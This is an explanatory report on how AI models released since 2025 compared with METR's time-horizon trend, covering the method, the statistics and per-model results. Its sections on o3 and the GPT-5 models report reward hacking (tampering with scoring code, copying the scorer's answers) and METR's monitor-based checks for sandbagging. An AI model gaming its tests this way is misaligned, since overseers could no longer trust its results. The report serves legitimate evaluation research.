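# How AI models released since 2025 compared with METR's published time-horizon trend

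## The time-horizon measure and the trend published in March 2025

METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent using the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour will usually complete a ten-minute task and usually fail at one that takes a full working day. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate, and it is always shorter.

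METR wanted a unit that could measure progress over many years. New models now quickly reach the top of any benchmark with a fixed set of questions, so no single benchmark can compare GPT-2, the text generator OpenAI released in 2019, with the coding agents of 2025. Human working time has no such ceiling in principle. In its announcement of 19 March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR wrote that if this continued, agents would be able to complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks on their own within five years.

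The time horizon measures task difficulty, though readers often take it for the length of time an agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where the group posts its measurements, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore finish or fail a task that takes a person two hours in a fraction of that time.

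### The tasks and the people who timed them

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper behind the announcement. Below, TH1 refers to this original suite, as distinct from TH1.1, the enlarged version of January 2026, and TH2, its successor.

The largest collection, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take a person from about one minute to around 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the agent looks up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and in a 56-minute task, it writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. RE-Bench added seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, each set at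 eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks, the Software Atomic Actions, take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password, completing one word of code or doing a small sum.

METR wrote these very short tasks because the older models could do almost nothing else. GPT-3, from 2020, passed 65% of the atomic actions but none of the HCAST tasks. Without the atomic actions, the trend would have started in 2023 and covered only two years. But most atomic actions take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so the suite measures time horizons between those lengths poorly.

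METR based task lengths on how long people took to complete the tasks. For HCAST, it hired professionals with relevant experience, gave them the same environment as the agents, recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and speed. Of roughly 460 attempts, 286 succeeded and passed screening. A task's length is the geometric mean of its successful attempt times, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, where an ordinary average would give 75. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because the spread of attempt times grows in proportion to their size, and because this mean predicted the models' performance better. METR's own staff timed the atomic actions in a purpose-built web application, since the normal setup adds seconds of overhead. Where no one had succeeded on an HCAST task under the standard conditions, the researchers estimated its length.

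This procedure distorts the human completion times in two opposite directions. The contractors' times were long because they had no prior knowledge of the projects. On real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A one-hour horizon therefore means tasks that take a newcomer an hour, which someone who knows the project could perhaps do in a few minutes. Discarding failed attempts makes the times too short, because it removes people who were slow or got stuck. This effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they underestimated the length of those tasks, and therefore the pace of improvement.

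The same problem appears when the researchers apply the method to humans. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours a task, so their horizon should be near eight hours, but the calculation gives about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people who gave up early and moved on to another task. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model matches a worker once its horizon passes eight hours.

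### From pass rates to a horizon

An agent, in METR's usage, is a model together with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs its work loop. METR now launches six independent runs per task, scores each one automatically as a pass or a fail, and has reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, which means getting a task scored as passed without doing what the instructions asked. Each agent then has a pass rate at every task length, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on short tasks to near 0 on long ones:

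p(t) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, p(t) is the agent's probability of completing it, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p(t) = σ(0) = 1/2. The fit finds the h and β that best match the results, separately for each agent.

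A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks that take people 15 minutes and passes 16 of them, then attempts 20 tasks that take people four hours and passes 4. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The logistic formula turns into two equations, because the logarithm of the odds equals β × (ln h − ln t):

β × (ln h − ln 15) = ln 4

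β × (ln h − ln 240) = −ln 4

Adding the two equations gives ln h = (ln 15 + ln 240) / 2, so h is the square root of 15 × 240, which is 60 minutes. Subtracting them gives β = 1. The agent therefore has a 50% horizon of one hour, although it never tried a one-hour task. The curve gives it a 67% chance of success on a 30-minute task and 11% on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models the ratio between the two horizons was a little larger, about a factor of five.

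METR uses all the tasks at once in its fits. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent good at one is usually good at the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

The curve hides much of the variation among tasks of similar length. METR reported that GPT-5 (OpenAI's model of August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes) always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Difficulty depends on more than length. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment, and found that each extra point lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 8 percentage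 points at a given length. Progress over time looked similar on the cleaner and messier tasks, which supports the measured rate of improvement but gives much less support to the horizon lengths themselves.

The scoring method also affects the horizon. When the researchers gave partial credit instead of a pass or a fail, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, was nearly two hours, about twice the headline value. They rejected that version as too generous, arguing that averaging a score of one half is easier than matching human performance half the time.

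### How METR makes its intervals

METR gives each horizon a 95% confidence interval, computed with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates how much the result would vary if the researchers had collected somewhat different data. A computer randomly draws task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as it started with. It then redraws tasks within each drawn family, and runs within each task, in the same way. Finally, it refits the curve and records the new horizon. After many rounds, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. Applying the same resampling to the whole set of models gives an interval for the doubling time.

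These intervals are wide mainly because of the choice of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares many defensible analysis methods and concludes that their results generally stay inside the published intervals, while adding or removing tasks changes the results a great deal. Most of the alternative methods lower the recent 50% estimates. The resampling accounts for chance in which tasks entered the suite, but it treats each task's human time as known. The note describes the noise in those time estimates as its greatest uncertainty.

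In the 2025 paper, success rates on individual tasks had a mean correlation of 0.73 across pairs of models, and 0.40 after the researchers adjusted for task length, so models tend to fail the same tasks. An unlucky selection of tasks should therefore push several horizons up or down together, which distorts the ratio between two models' horizons less than either horizon alone. The ratio benefits less when one model is much stronger than the other, because the weaker model almost always fails the long tasks that determine the stronger model's horizon.

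### The line of March 2025

In this report, "the published trend" means the line that Kwa and colleagues fitted in the first version of their paper. For 11 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, they plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a plot represents exponential growth. The doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes.

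The trend line fit the data closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.96 under every variant the researchers tried. But the data cover about ten doublings, and over that range R² stays high even when models miss the line by a sizeable amount. If the models were spread evenly over the ten doublings, an R² of 0.96 would still allow a typical miss of about a factor of 1.5 (rough arithmetic, not a figure from the paper). A later model that lands 40% above the line would therefore be within the scatter of the original data.

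Kwa and colleagues also tried straight-line growth and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but both fitted poorly. They declined to try more flexible shapes, which with so few models would mostly have fitted noise. Whether growth is faster than exponential has been disputed since. Extending the exponential, they expected a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, which at 212 days each is 4.3 years, so the centre of that range is the middle of 2029.

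In the paper's abstract, the researchers warned that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". In exploratory work without the atomic actions, the time horizon of models released from 2023 onward grew at a rate within 11% of the six-year rate. For the 2024 models alone, however, the doubling time fell to about three months. The researchers had little confidence in a slope based on so few models from a single year, and could not tell whether it was noise. They suggested, as a possible cause, that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. This could keep the pace high, or it could be a single boost that fades once the easy gains are gone. They calculated that if the faster pace held, models would probably reach a one-month horizon in 2027 and might reach it as early as late 2026.

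Anyone who looks up the paper today will probably find a different baseline from the one published in March 2025. The conference version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, as the frontier model, with a horizon of around 110 minutes. A revision whose tables include o3 and o4-mini gives a long-run doubling time of 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts it at 196 days, still "around 7 months". These later versions aren't wrong, but testing o3 against a line fitted partly to o3 would be circular, and only the March 2025 version was fixed before the later models appeared. The choice of line would have a modest effect on the verdicts, since one year out the 196-day line is about 10% higher than the 212-day line.

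### The test

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, is the starting point. For a model released d days later, the published trend implies

predicted horizon = 59 minutes × 2^(d / 212)

and the observed-to-predicted ratio is the measured horizon divided by that prediction. A ratio of 1 means that the model is on the line, and a ratio above 1 that it is ahead. A model released exactly one year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a predicted horizon of 195 minutes, or about three and a quarter hours. If METR measures it at six hours, the ratio is 1.85. The ratio also converts into time. Its base-2 logarithm, multiplied by 212 days, says how early the model arrived, in this case by about 188 days.

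Anchoring the line on one model keeps the arithmetic simple but can introduce error, because the regression line need not pass through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's point, and that point has its own error. For instance, the model's horizon is rounded to "around 50 minutes" in the paper's abstract, and using 50 instead of 59 would raise every ratio by 18%. For models that METR measured on a later suite, the fair anchor is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on that suite, so that a change in the tasks is not mistaken for a change in the models.

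The test applies only to frontier models, those with the longest measured horizon at their release. METR's trend describes how fast the best available system improves, and companies also release models that are cheaper, smaller or built for something else. A single model below the record is therefore not evidence against the trend. Claude 3 Opus, for example, came out in March 2024 with a horizon of 6.4 minutes, below the 8.6 minutes of a GPT-4 version from the previous November. A long stretch without a new record would count against the trend, as would records that fall further and further below the trend line.

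The rule requires some caution because METR states that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. The list may therefore lack a new record only because METR did not measure the model that would have set it. Any list of record-holders is also biased slightly upward, because when several models of similar strength have noisy scores, the one with the highest score is more likely than the others to have been lucky with its tasks.

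Most of the disagreement about the later models comes from the choice of line. The faster line, fitted only to models since 2023 or 2024, has a doubling time of three to five months, depending on who fits it and to which models. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and now grow about tenfold, which corresponds to one doubling in 110 days. The invented six-hour model from above fares very differently against each candidate:

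| Doubling time | Predicted horizon one year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Ratio for a model measured at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 249 days (slow end of the published interval) | 2 h 43 min | 2.2 |
| 212 days (published trend) | 3 h 15 min | 1.85 |
| 171 days (fast end of the published interval) | 4 h 19 min | 1.4 |
| 110 days (tenfold a year) | 9 h 50 min | 0.6 |
| About 3 months (models of 2024 only) | 15 h 44 min | 0.4 |

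The same measurement is well above trend on one row and well below it on another, so a claim that a model "beat the trend" needs to name the doubling time. The spread also widens every month. Kwa and colleagues made the point with an older model, o1, whose horizon was 39 minutes. Assuming, for illustration, a doubling time of 218 days, they put a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would slip by 0.6 years if all their horizons were too long by a factor of two, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

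## o3 and o4-mini as the first test of the trend

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, four weeks after METR announced its trend and 51 days after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the published trend. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. They can use tools such as a web browser and Python while reasoning. METR tested both models before release, so its results were the first that could contradict the trend.

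### How METR tested the models

OpenAI described the test in its safety report, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before the final one. OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal results and background to help interpret them. METR thought the time was short. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, it wrote that it had "only tested the model with simple agent scaffolds" and expected better performance with more effort. The finished models may therefore have had longer horizons than METR reported.

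METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. OpenAI published both estimates without confidence intervals and warned that METR had updated its tasks, so the figures were not directly comparable with the March results. A METR employee wrote in the LessWrong discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* that the update to HCAST added newer tasks, clarified instructions and fixed bugs, without shifting its focus. The employee said METR had retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks, where its horizon was 54 minutes, and had also run o3 and o4-mini on the original tasks to add them to the trend plot.

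A commenter in the same discussion asked whether the comparison was fair. Agents running on o3 and o4-mini could use up to 16 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on an HCAST task, while those running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use only 2 million. The METR employee replied that METR had chosen 2 million because performance levels off well before that, but conceded that the choice might be out of date. Kwa and colleagues later plotted success rates against cost and found that most models' rates levelled off far below their limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lower limit probably explains little of the gap.

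### How far o3 was above the line

METR's later table of TH1 results lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes and o3 at 94 minutes. The published trend doubles every 212 days, so it grows by a factor of 2^(51/212), or 1.18, in the 51 days between the two releases. That implies a horizon of 66 minutes for o3. The observed horizon was 1.4 times as long, which means o3 arrived about 107 days ahead of the trend.

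The 95% confidence interval for o3 runs from 48 to 165 minutes, or about 0.7 to 2.5 times the time horizon predicted by the seven-month doubling trend. The prediction lies well inside this interval, but the measurement alone is also compatible with o3 being a quarter below the trend or far above it.

o4-mini was never the frontier model, since o3 came out on the same day with a longer horizon. On the April figures its ratio is about 1.2. If its interval is as wide in proportion as o3's, it runs from a little under 40 minutes to a little over two hours (rough scaling, not a METR estimate).

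METR has measured o3 more than once, and the ratio depends a good deal on which measurement one takes:

| Measurement | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Published trend's value for o3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, updated tasks | 54 min | about 90 min | 64 min | 1.4 |
| TH1, METR's later table | 56 min | 94 min | 66 min | 1.4 |
| TH1 tasks, new evaluation software | 59 min | 78 min | 70 min | 1.1 |
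| Conference version of the paper | 59 min (March 2025 figure) | 110 min | 70 min | 1.6 |

The third row comes from a comparison METR made when it replaced Vivaria, its in-house evaluation software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose slightly. METR found that o3's success rates were significantly higher under Vivaria and concluded that the model was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold, including the prompts. The change of software removed most of o3's lead over the trend line. Using its enlarged task suite of January 2026, METR estimated o3's horizon at 121 minutes.

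Kwa and colleagues nonetheless reported that o3 lay above the long-run trend with p = 0.006. If o3 were on the trend, measurement noise alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large. The result held when they gave partial credit for tasks. It is compatible with an interval that includes the prediction because much of the interval's width comes from the choice of tasks, which affects o3 and the older models alike. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon. However, the p-value comes from the version of the paper in which o3's horizon is 110 minutes. The evidence would presumably be weaker at 94 minutes, and weaker still at 78.

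### Reward hacking in o3's runs

o3 sometimes cheated. In some runs it tampered with the code that scored or timed its work, and in others it found the answer that the scorer was using and returned it as its own. OpenAI put the rate at roughly 1% of all attempts, but it varied greatly between tasks. On one RE-Bench task, where the agent had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, METR caught o3 successfully altering the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

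METR gave a fuller account two months later in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). An earlier version of o3 had cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often. METR suspected that the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. Misunderstanding does not explain all of the cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On another task, telling it not to cheat made almost no difference.

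METR scored successful hacks as failures when it estimated the time horizons, and OpenAI reported only those estimates. Counting the hacks as passes would have lengthened o3's horizon, and the success rates that Kwa and colleagues published give some idea of where the increase would come from. On HCAST, o3 passed 65% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58%. Even if every suspected hack had worked and counted as a pass, o3's rate would have risen by less than one point, which is small next to its seven-point lead.

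RE-Bench could have affected the estimate more, because its seven tasks are among the longest in the suite and extra passes on long tasks push the fitted curve towards longer horizons. o3 passed 40% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Counting the hacks as passes would have raised o3's pass rate by at most about 30 percentage points, and by less in practice, because many of the attempts to cheat failed.

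METR's choice was cautious, as o3 might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. But it could only count cheating runs as failures if it detected them. For HCAST, it had another model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed them by hand; for RE-Bench, it inspected runs with implausibly high scores. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they agreed on two cases, and each missed at least one that the other found. METR concluded that it may have significantly undercounted the cheating. Because o3 seemed to cheat substantially more often than earlier models, any undetected cheating would lengthen its time horizon more than theirs and exaggerate how far it was above the trend line.

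The RE-Bench results are also shaky because they come from so few tasks. In the LessWrong thread *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, a reader was puzzled that o3 had the longest horizon although other models had beaten it on RE-Bench in the April evaluation. A reply pointed out that the RE-Bench comparison used five tasks, while the horizon estimate used almost 200. The same caution applies to the later figures, in which o3 did much better than the others.

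### The first reactions

According to OpenAI's summary, METR found capabilities beyond those of any other public model and above METR's projections. Thomas Kwa, the time-horizon paper's first author, wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the evaluation that o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin, and that horizons had been doubling every three and a half months over the previous year. He calculated that at that pace the leading horizon would reach 16 hours in another 12 months, and METR would no longer be able to measure it with HCAST. With the long-term trend's seven-month doubling time, the same growth would take two years. In May 2026, about a month after the date Kwa had projected, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

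Kwa guessed that the faster pace would hold only on well-defined tasks, which companies can score automatically and therefore use for reinforcement learning. Horizons on those tasks would double every three to four months, while horizons on more realistic work would keep doubling every seven. He gave three reasons. In his own work, he saw a growing gap between what models could do on well-defined tasks and how useful they were in METR's codebase. A four-month doubling time was faster than progress in most other domains. And he took the reward hacking as a sign that reinforcement learning was also teaching models behaviour that was no use on realistic tasks. He expected the pattern to break eventually, perhaps when companies learned to apply reinforcement learning to realistic work or when its returns diminished, but had no idea when.

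This guess is about a different quantity from the one METR measured. Every task in METR's suite is scored automatically, so a fast-rising horizon on the suite fits both a general speed-up and the narrower one Kwa described. Another commenter wrote that their remaining hope for slow AI progress increasingly depended on the gains being limited to tasks with checkable answers. They also saw the result as an early sign that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was right about superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Showing such growth requires comparing at least two successive doubling times, but o3's horizon was less than double Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

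METR was more restrained, writing in its *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) that AI capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

### What two models after seven weeks could establish

o3 was released seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a quarter of a doubling on the published trend, so the competing lines were still close together. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, a 212-day doubling time gives 66 minutes at o3's release date, a 110-day doubling time gives 77 minutes, and a three-month one gives 83. The estimate for o3 was 94 minutes, above all three, but its interval contains all of them, so the result could not show which line was right.

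Calculating a new doubling time from the two models would have been less reliable. METR's later TH1 figures imply a doubling every 68 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. With the new evaluation software, the same models and tasks give a doubling time of 127 days.

o4-mini adds little evidence beyond o3. OpenAI released both on the same day after similar training, and METR ran them on the same tasks, so whatever made one score well probably helped the other too. Release dates also depend partly on business decisions. If OpenAI had released o3 at the start of August 2025, the same model would have fallen on the seven-month trend line. A deviation of this size is also within the scatter of the models that Kwa and colleagues originally fitted.

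The result did count against a slowdown. A developer had beaten the previous record within two months, and o3 was between 10% and 70% above the line on all of METR's measurements. Together with the fast growth among the 2024 models, this was a good reason to take the faster line seriously, but the data could not yet distinguish a lasting change of pace from one strong release. METR needed models from later in the year to do that, because the 212-day and 110-day lines, both starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, do not differ by a factor of two until October 2025.

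## Frontier releases from May to November 2025

Between 22 May and 19 November 2025, Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI released eight proprietary models that METR measured on its original suite, TH1. The last, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, came out almost nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By then, trend lines with seven-month and four-month doubling times were nearly a factor of two apart, so these models were a better test of the two trends than o3 had been.

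The horizons in the table come from the TH1 results that METR listed in January 2026, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which that list omits. Its figure comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdko, 2025), a LessWrong thread in which a user posted METR's results as they appeared. The published trend starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes on the same suite and doubles every 212 days. The second ratio uses the same starting point but a doubling time of four months (122 days).

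| Model | Release date | 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Published trend | Ratio to published trend | Ratio to four-month line | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, for comparison | 16 April | 94 (48–165) | 66 | 1.4 | 1.3 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 75 (38–132) | 74 | 1.0 | 0.8 | no |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 86 (44–144) | 74 | 1.2 | 0.9 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 5 June | 39 | 78 | 0.5 | 0.4 | no |
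| Grok 4 | 9 July | 109 (48–235) | 87 | 1.3 | 0.9 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 114 (56–215) | 95 | 1.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 (68–281) | 96 | 1.4 | 1.0 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 122 (59–252) | 114 | 1.1 | 0.6 | no |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 (81–411) | 135 | 1.3 | 0.7 | yes |

The four models that set records have time horizons 1.2 to 1.4 times what the published trend predicts, about the same ratio as o3's. Except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models that set no record are on the published trend or slightly above it. Every interval in the table contains the predictions of both the published trend and the four-month line, so no single model can rule out either pace. The pattern across models is more informative. From April to November, the ratios to the published trend stay roughly level, while the ratios to the four-month line drift down.

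Some of the records were set by margins too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.1's time horizon was five minutes longer than Grok 4's, and the model held the record for two days. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, but METR still saw little point in asking whether a model was just below the previous best or 10% or 20% above it. Grok 4's lead over o3 (16%) and Opus 4.1's lead over Grok 4 (5%) are both that small. GPT-5's horizon was 47% longer than o3's, which is firmer evidence of progress at the frontier.

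METR first announced slightly shorter horizons for Opus 4 (80 minutes), Sonnet 4.5 (113 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (162 minutes). Using those figures would lower the models' ratios by 6 or 7%, which would not change any conclusion here. The change of task suite matters more, since GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes on TH1.1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the outlier, at half the predicted horizon. This surprised people in tdko's thread, because several considered it an excellent model, and one trusted it more than any other not to flatter him. Another commenter was less surprised, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten o3 at olympiad mathematics but scored only 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes. He reckoned that this score corresponded to a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR's tasks test sustained work with software tools, and a model can be strong elsewhere without being good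 at that. For the trend, the result shows only that Google did not hold the record in June.

### How METR tested GPT-5

METR published full reports on two of the eight models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each on the day OpenAI released the model. It tested both models in partnership with OpenAI. For GPT-5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes.

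The report was mainly a risk assessment. METR concluded that GPT-5, and any models OpenAI might soon build from it, were unlikely to be able to automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control. METR based that judgment partly on the time horizon, so it had to consider whether GPT-5 might be scoring below its real ability, including through deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging.

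METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two new checks. METR used an AI monitor to read GPT-5's reasoning. This helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and revealed many cases of cheating. METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had trained the model and what it knew of the model's abilities. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

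METR also checked whether the model or the task was at fault in failed runs. Some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. When METR later removed seven such tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by about 28%, to nearly three hours. This suggests METR's headline figure was somewhat too low. But the broken tasks affect other models too, so it would be wrong to raise the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 28% without also adjusting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon.

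### How METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of GPT-5.1 that OpenAI trained for long coding jobs. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results, so METR collected the main ones again. Two days later it sent OpenAI a draft.

The agent could use up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget METR had ever allowed. METR raised the limit because OpenAI's interface made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action. Success rates rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. OpenAI's own coding scaffold, Codex, did much worse than METR's, with an estimated horizon below an hour. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working, and said it could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

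Reward hacking had a larger effect. METR ran a monitor built on GPT-5 over 385 runs on the longer tasks. The monitor, which had caught 95% of a set of known hacks by earlier models, flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers judged 14 of them to be real cheating. METR counted those 14, fewer than 4% of the runs, as failures, which shortened the horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Had METR counted the hacks as successes, the model would have been about 1.7 times above the published trend. Counting them as failures seems right, since METR describes the cases as unambiguous, but the result depends heavily on a handful of runs.

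Removing the seven faulty tasks gave a time horizon of 3 hours 28 minutes (a 28% increase, the same as for GPT-5). Also counting the hacks as successes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still did not find alarming.

METR expected that a model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell it was being tested, because earlier models often had. It therefore looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning: 31 from machine-learning research tasks, 30 from scenarios that tempt a model to harm someone, and 20 from scenarios that call for planning to subvert oversight. An AI monitor flagged seven runs, but inspection showed that all were false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. METR called its evidence weak and said it might not find direct signs of sandbagging even if the model was doing it. The horizon, OpenAI's other benchmark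 scores and METR's own impression of the model were more reassuring, because all three suggested a mild improvement on GPT-5.

Some of METR's assessment relies on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. Under METR's non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's legal and communications teams had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

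METR also gave the agent two projects and scored the results by hand: a program for finding when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. Each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The agent failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, although one stargazing attempt got noticeably further.

METR called the result "an on-trend improvement" on GPT-5, and said that it fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends and within the 95% interval of both. Under the fastest growth it considered plausible, METR projected a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes in April 2026. This was the 97.5th percentile of many projections, each based on a possible combination, drawn from METR's data, of the model's horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's models. The projections assumed that OpenAI might have had a model this strong 60 days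 before the release. METR noted that it had been making such projections for only eight months, and that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

### Which models METR measured

METR has limited capacity and does not promise to measure every notable release. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, and also tests some models for research or out of curiosity. It publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. METR says a full test takes at least one to two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs.

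METR can start evaluating a model before release when it works with the developer. METR's list of *Evaluation reports* marks those on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as partnerships, and METR takes no payment for such work. It added xAI's Grok 4 to the chart without publishing a full report, as it did with the Claude and Gemini models of these months. Grok 4 was added on 20 July, 11 days after its release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same week as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR did not add it until February 2026. In late November 2025 the chart therefore had no result for Google's newest model, and readers could not tell whether it had set a record.

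METR also measured several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All were well below the trend line. According to a summary on Pulse Augur, a site that collects AI research, METR's June 2025 report found that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 had about the same autonomous capabilities as the frontier models of late 2024. The best of them, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, had a horizon of 32 minutes. The report also covered some of Alibaba's Qwen models, which did no better. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, reached 45 minutes in August.

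Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early November, had a horizon of 58 minutes, almost the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On this test, Kimi was more than eight months behind the frontier and at less than half the published trend's value. METR tested it through an outside hosting company, which had to run the model correctly and keep no data on METR's private tasks. A flaw in the hosting could have lowered the score, but it is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Under the rule for frontier models, none of these results counts against the trend.

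### The autumn dispute over a slowdown

Many people decided in August 2025 that AI progress was stalling, for reasons that had little to do with time horizons. GPT-5 launched with a faulty router (the component that decides which version of the model answers a question), tight usage limits and a personality that users disliked. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported a general narrative that AI was approaching its limits. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was pleased that leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks". Transformer replied that OpenAI had given a famous name to a refinement, since GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, and that GPT-5 fitted the exponential trend on METR's chart perfectly.

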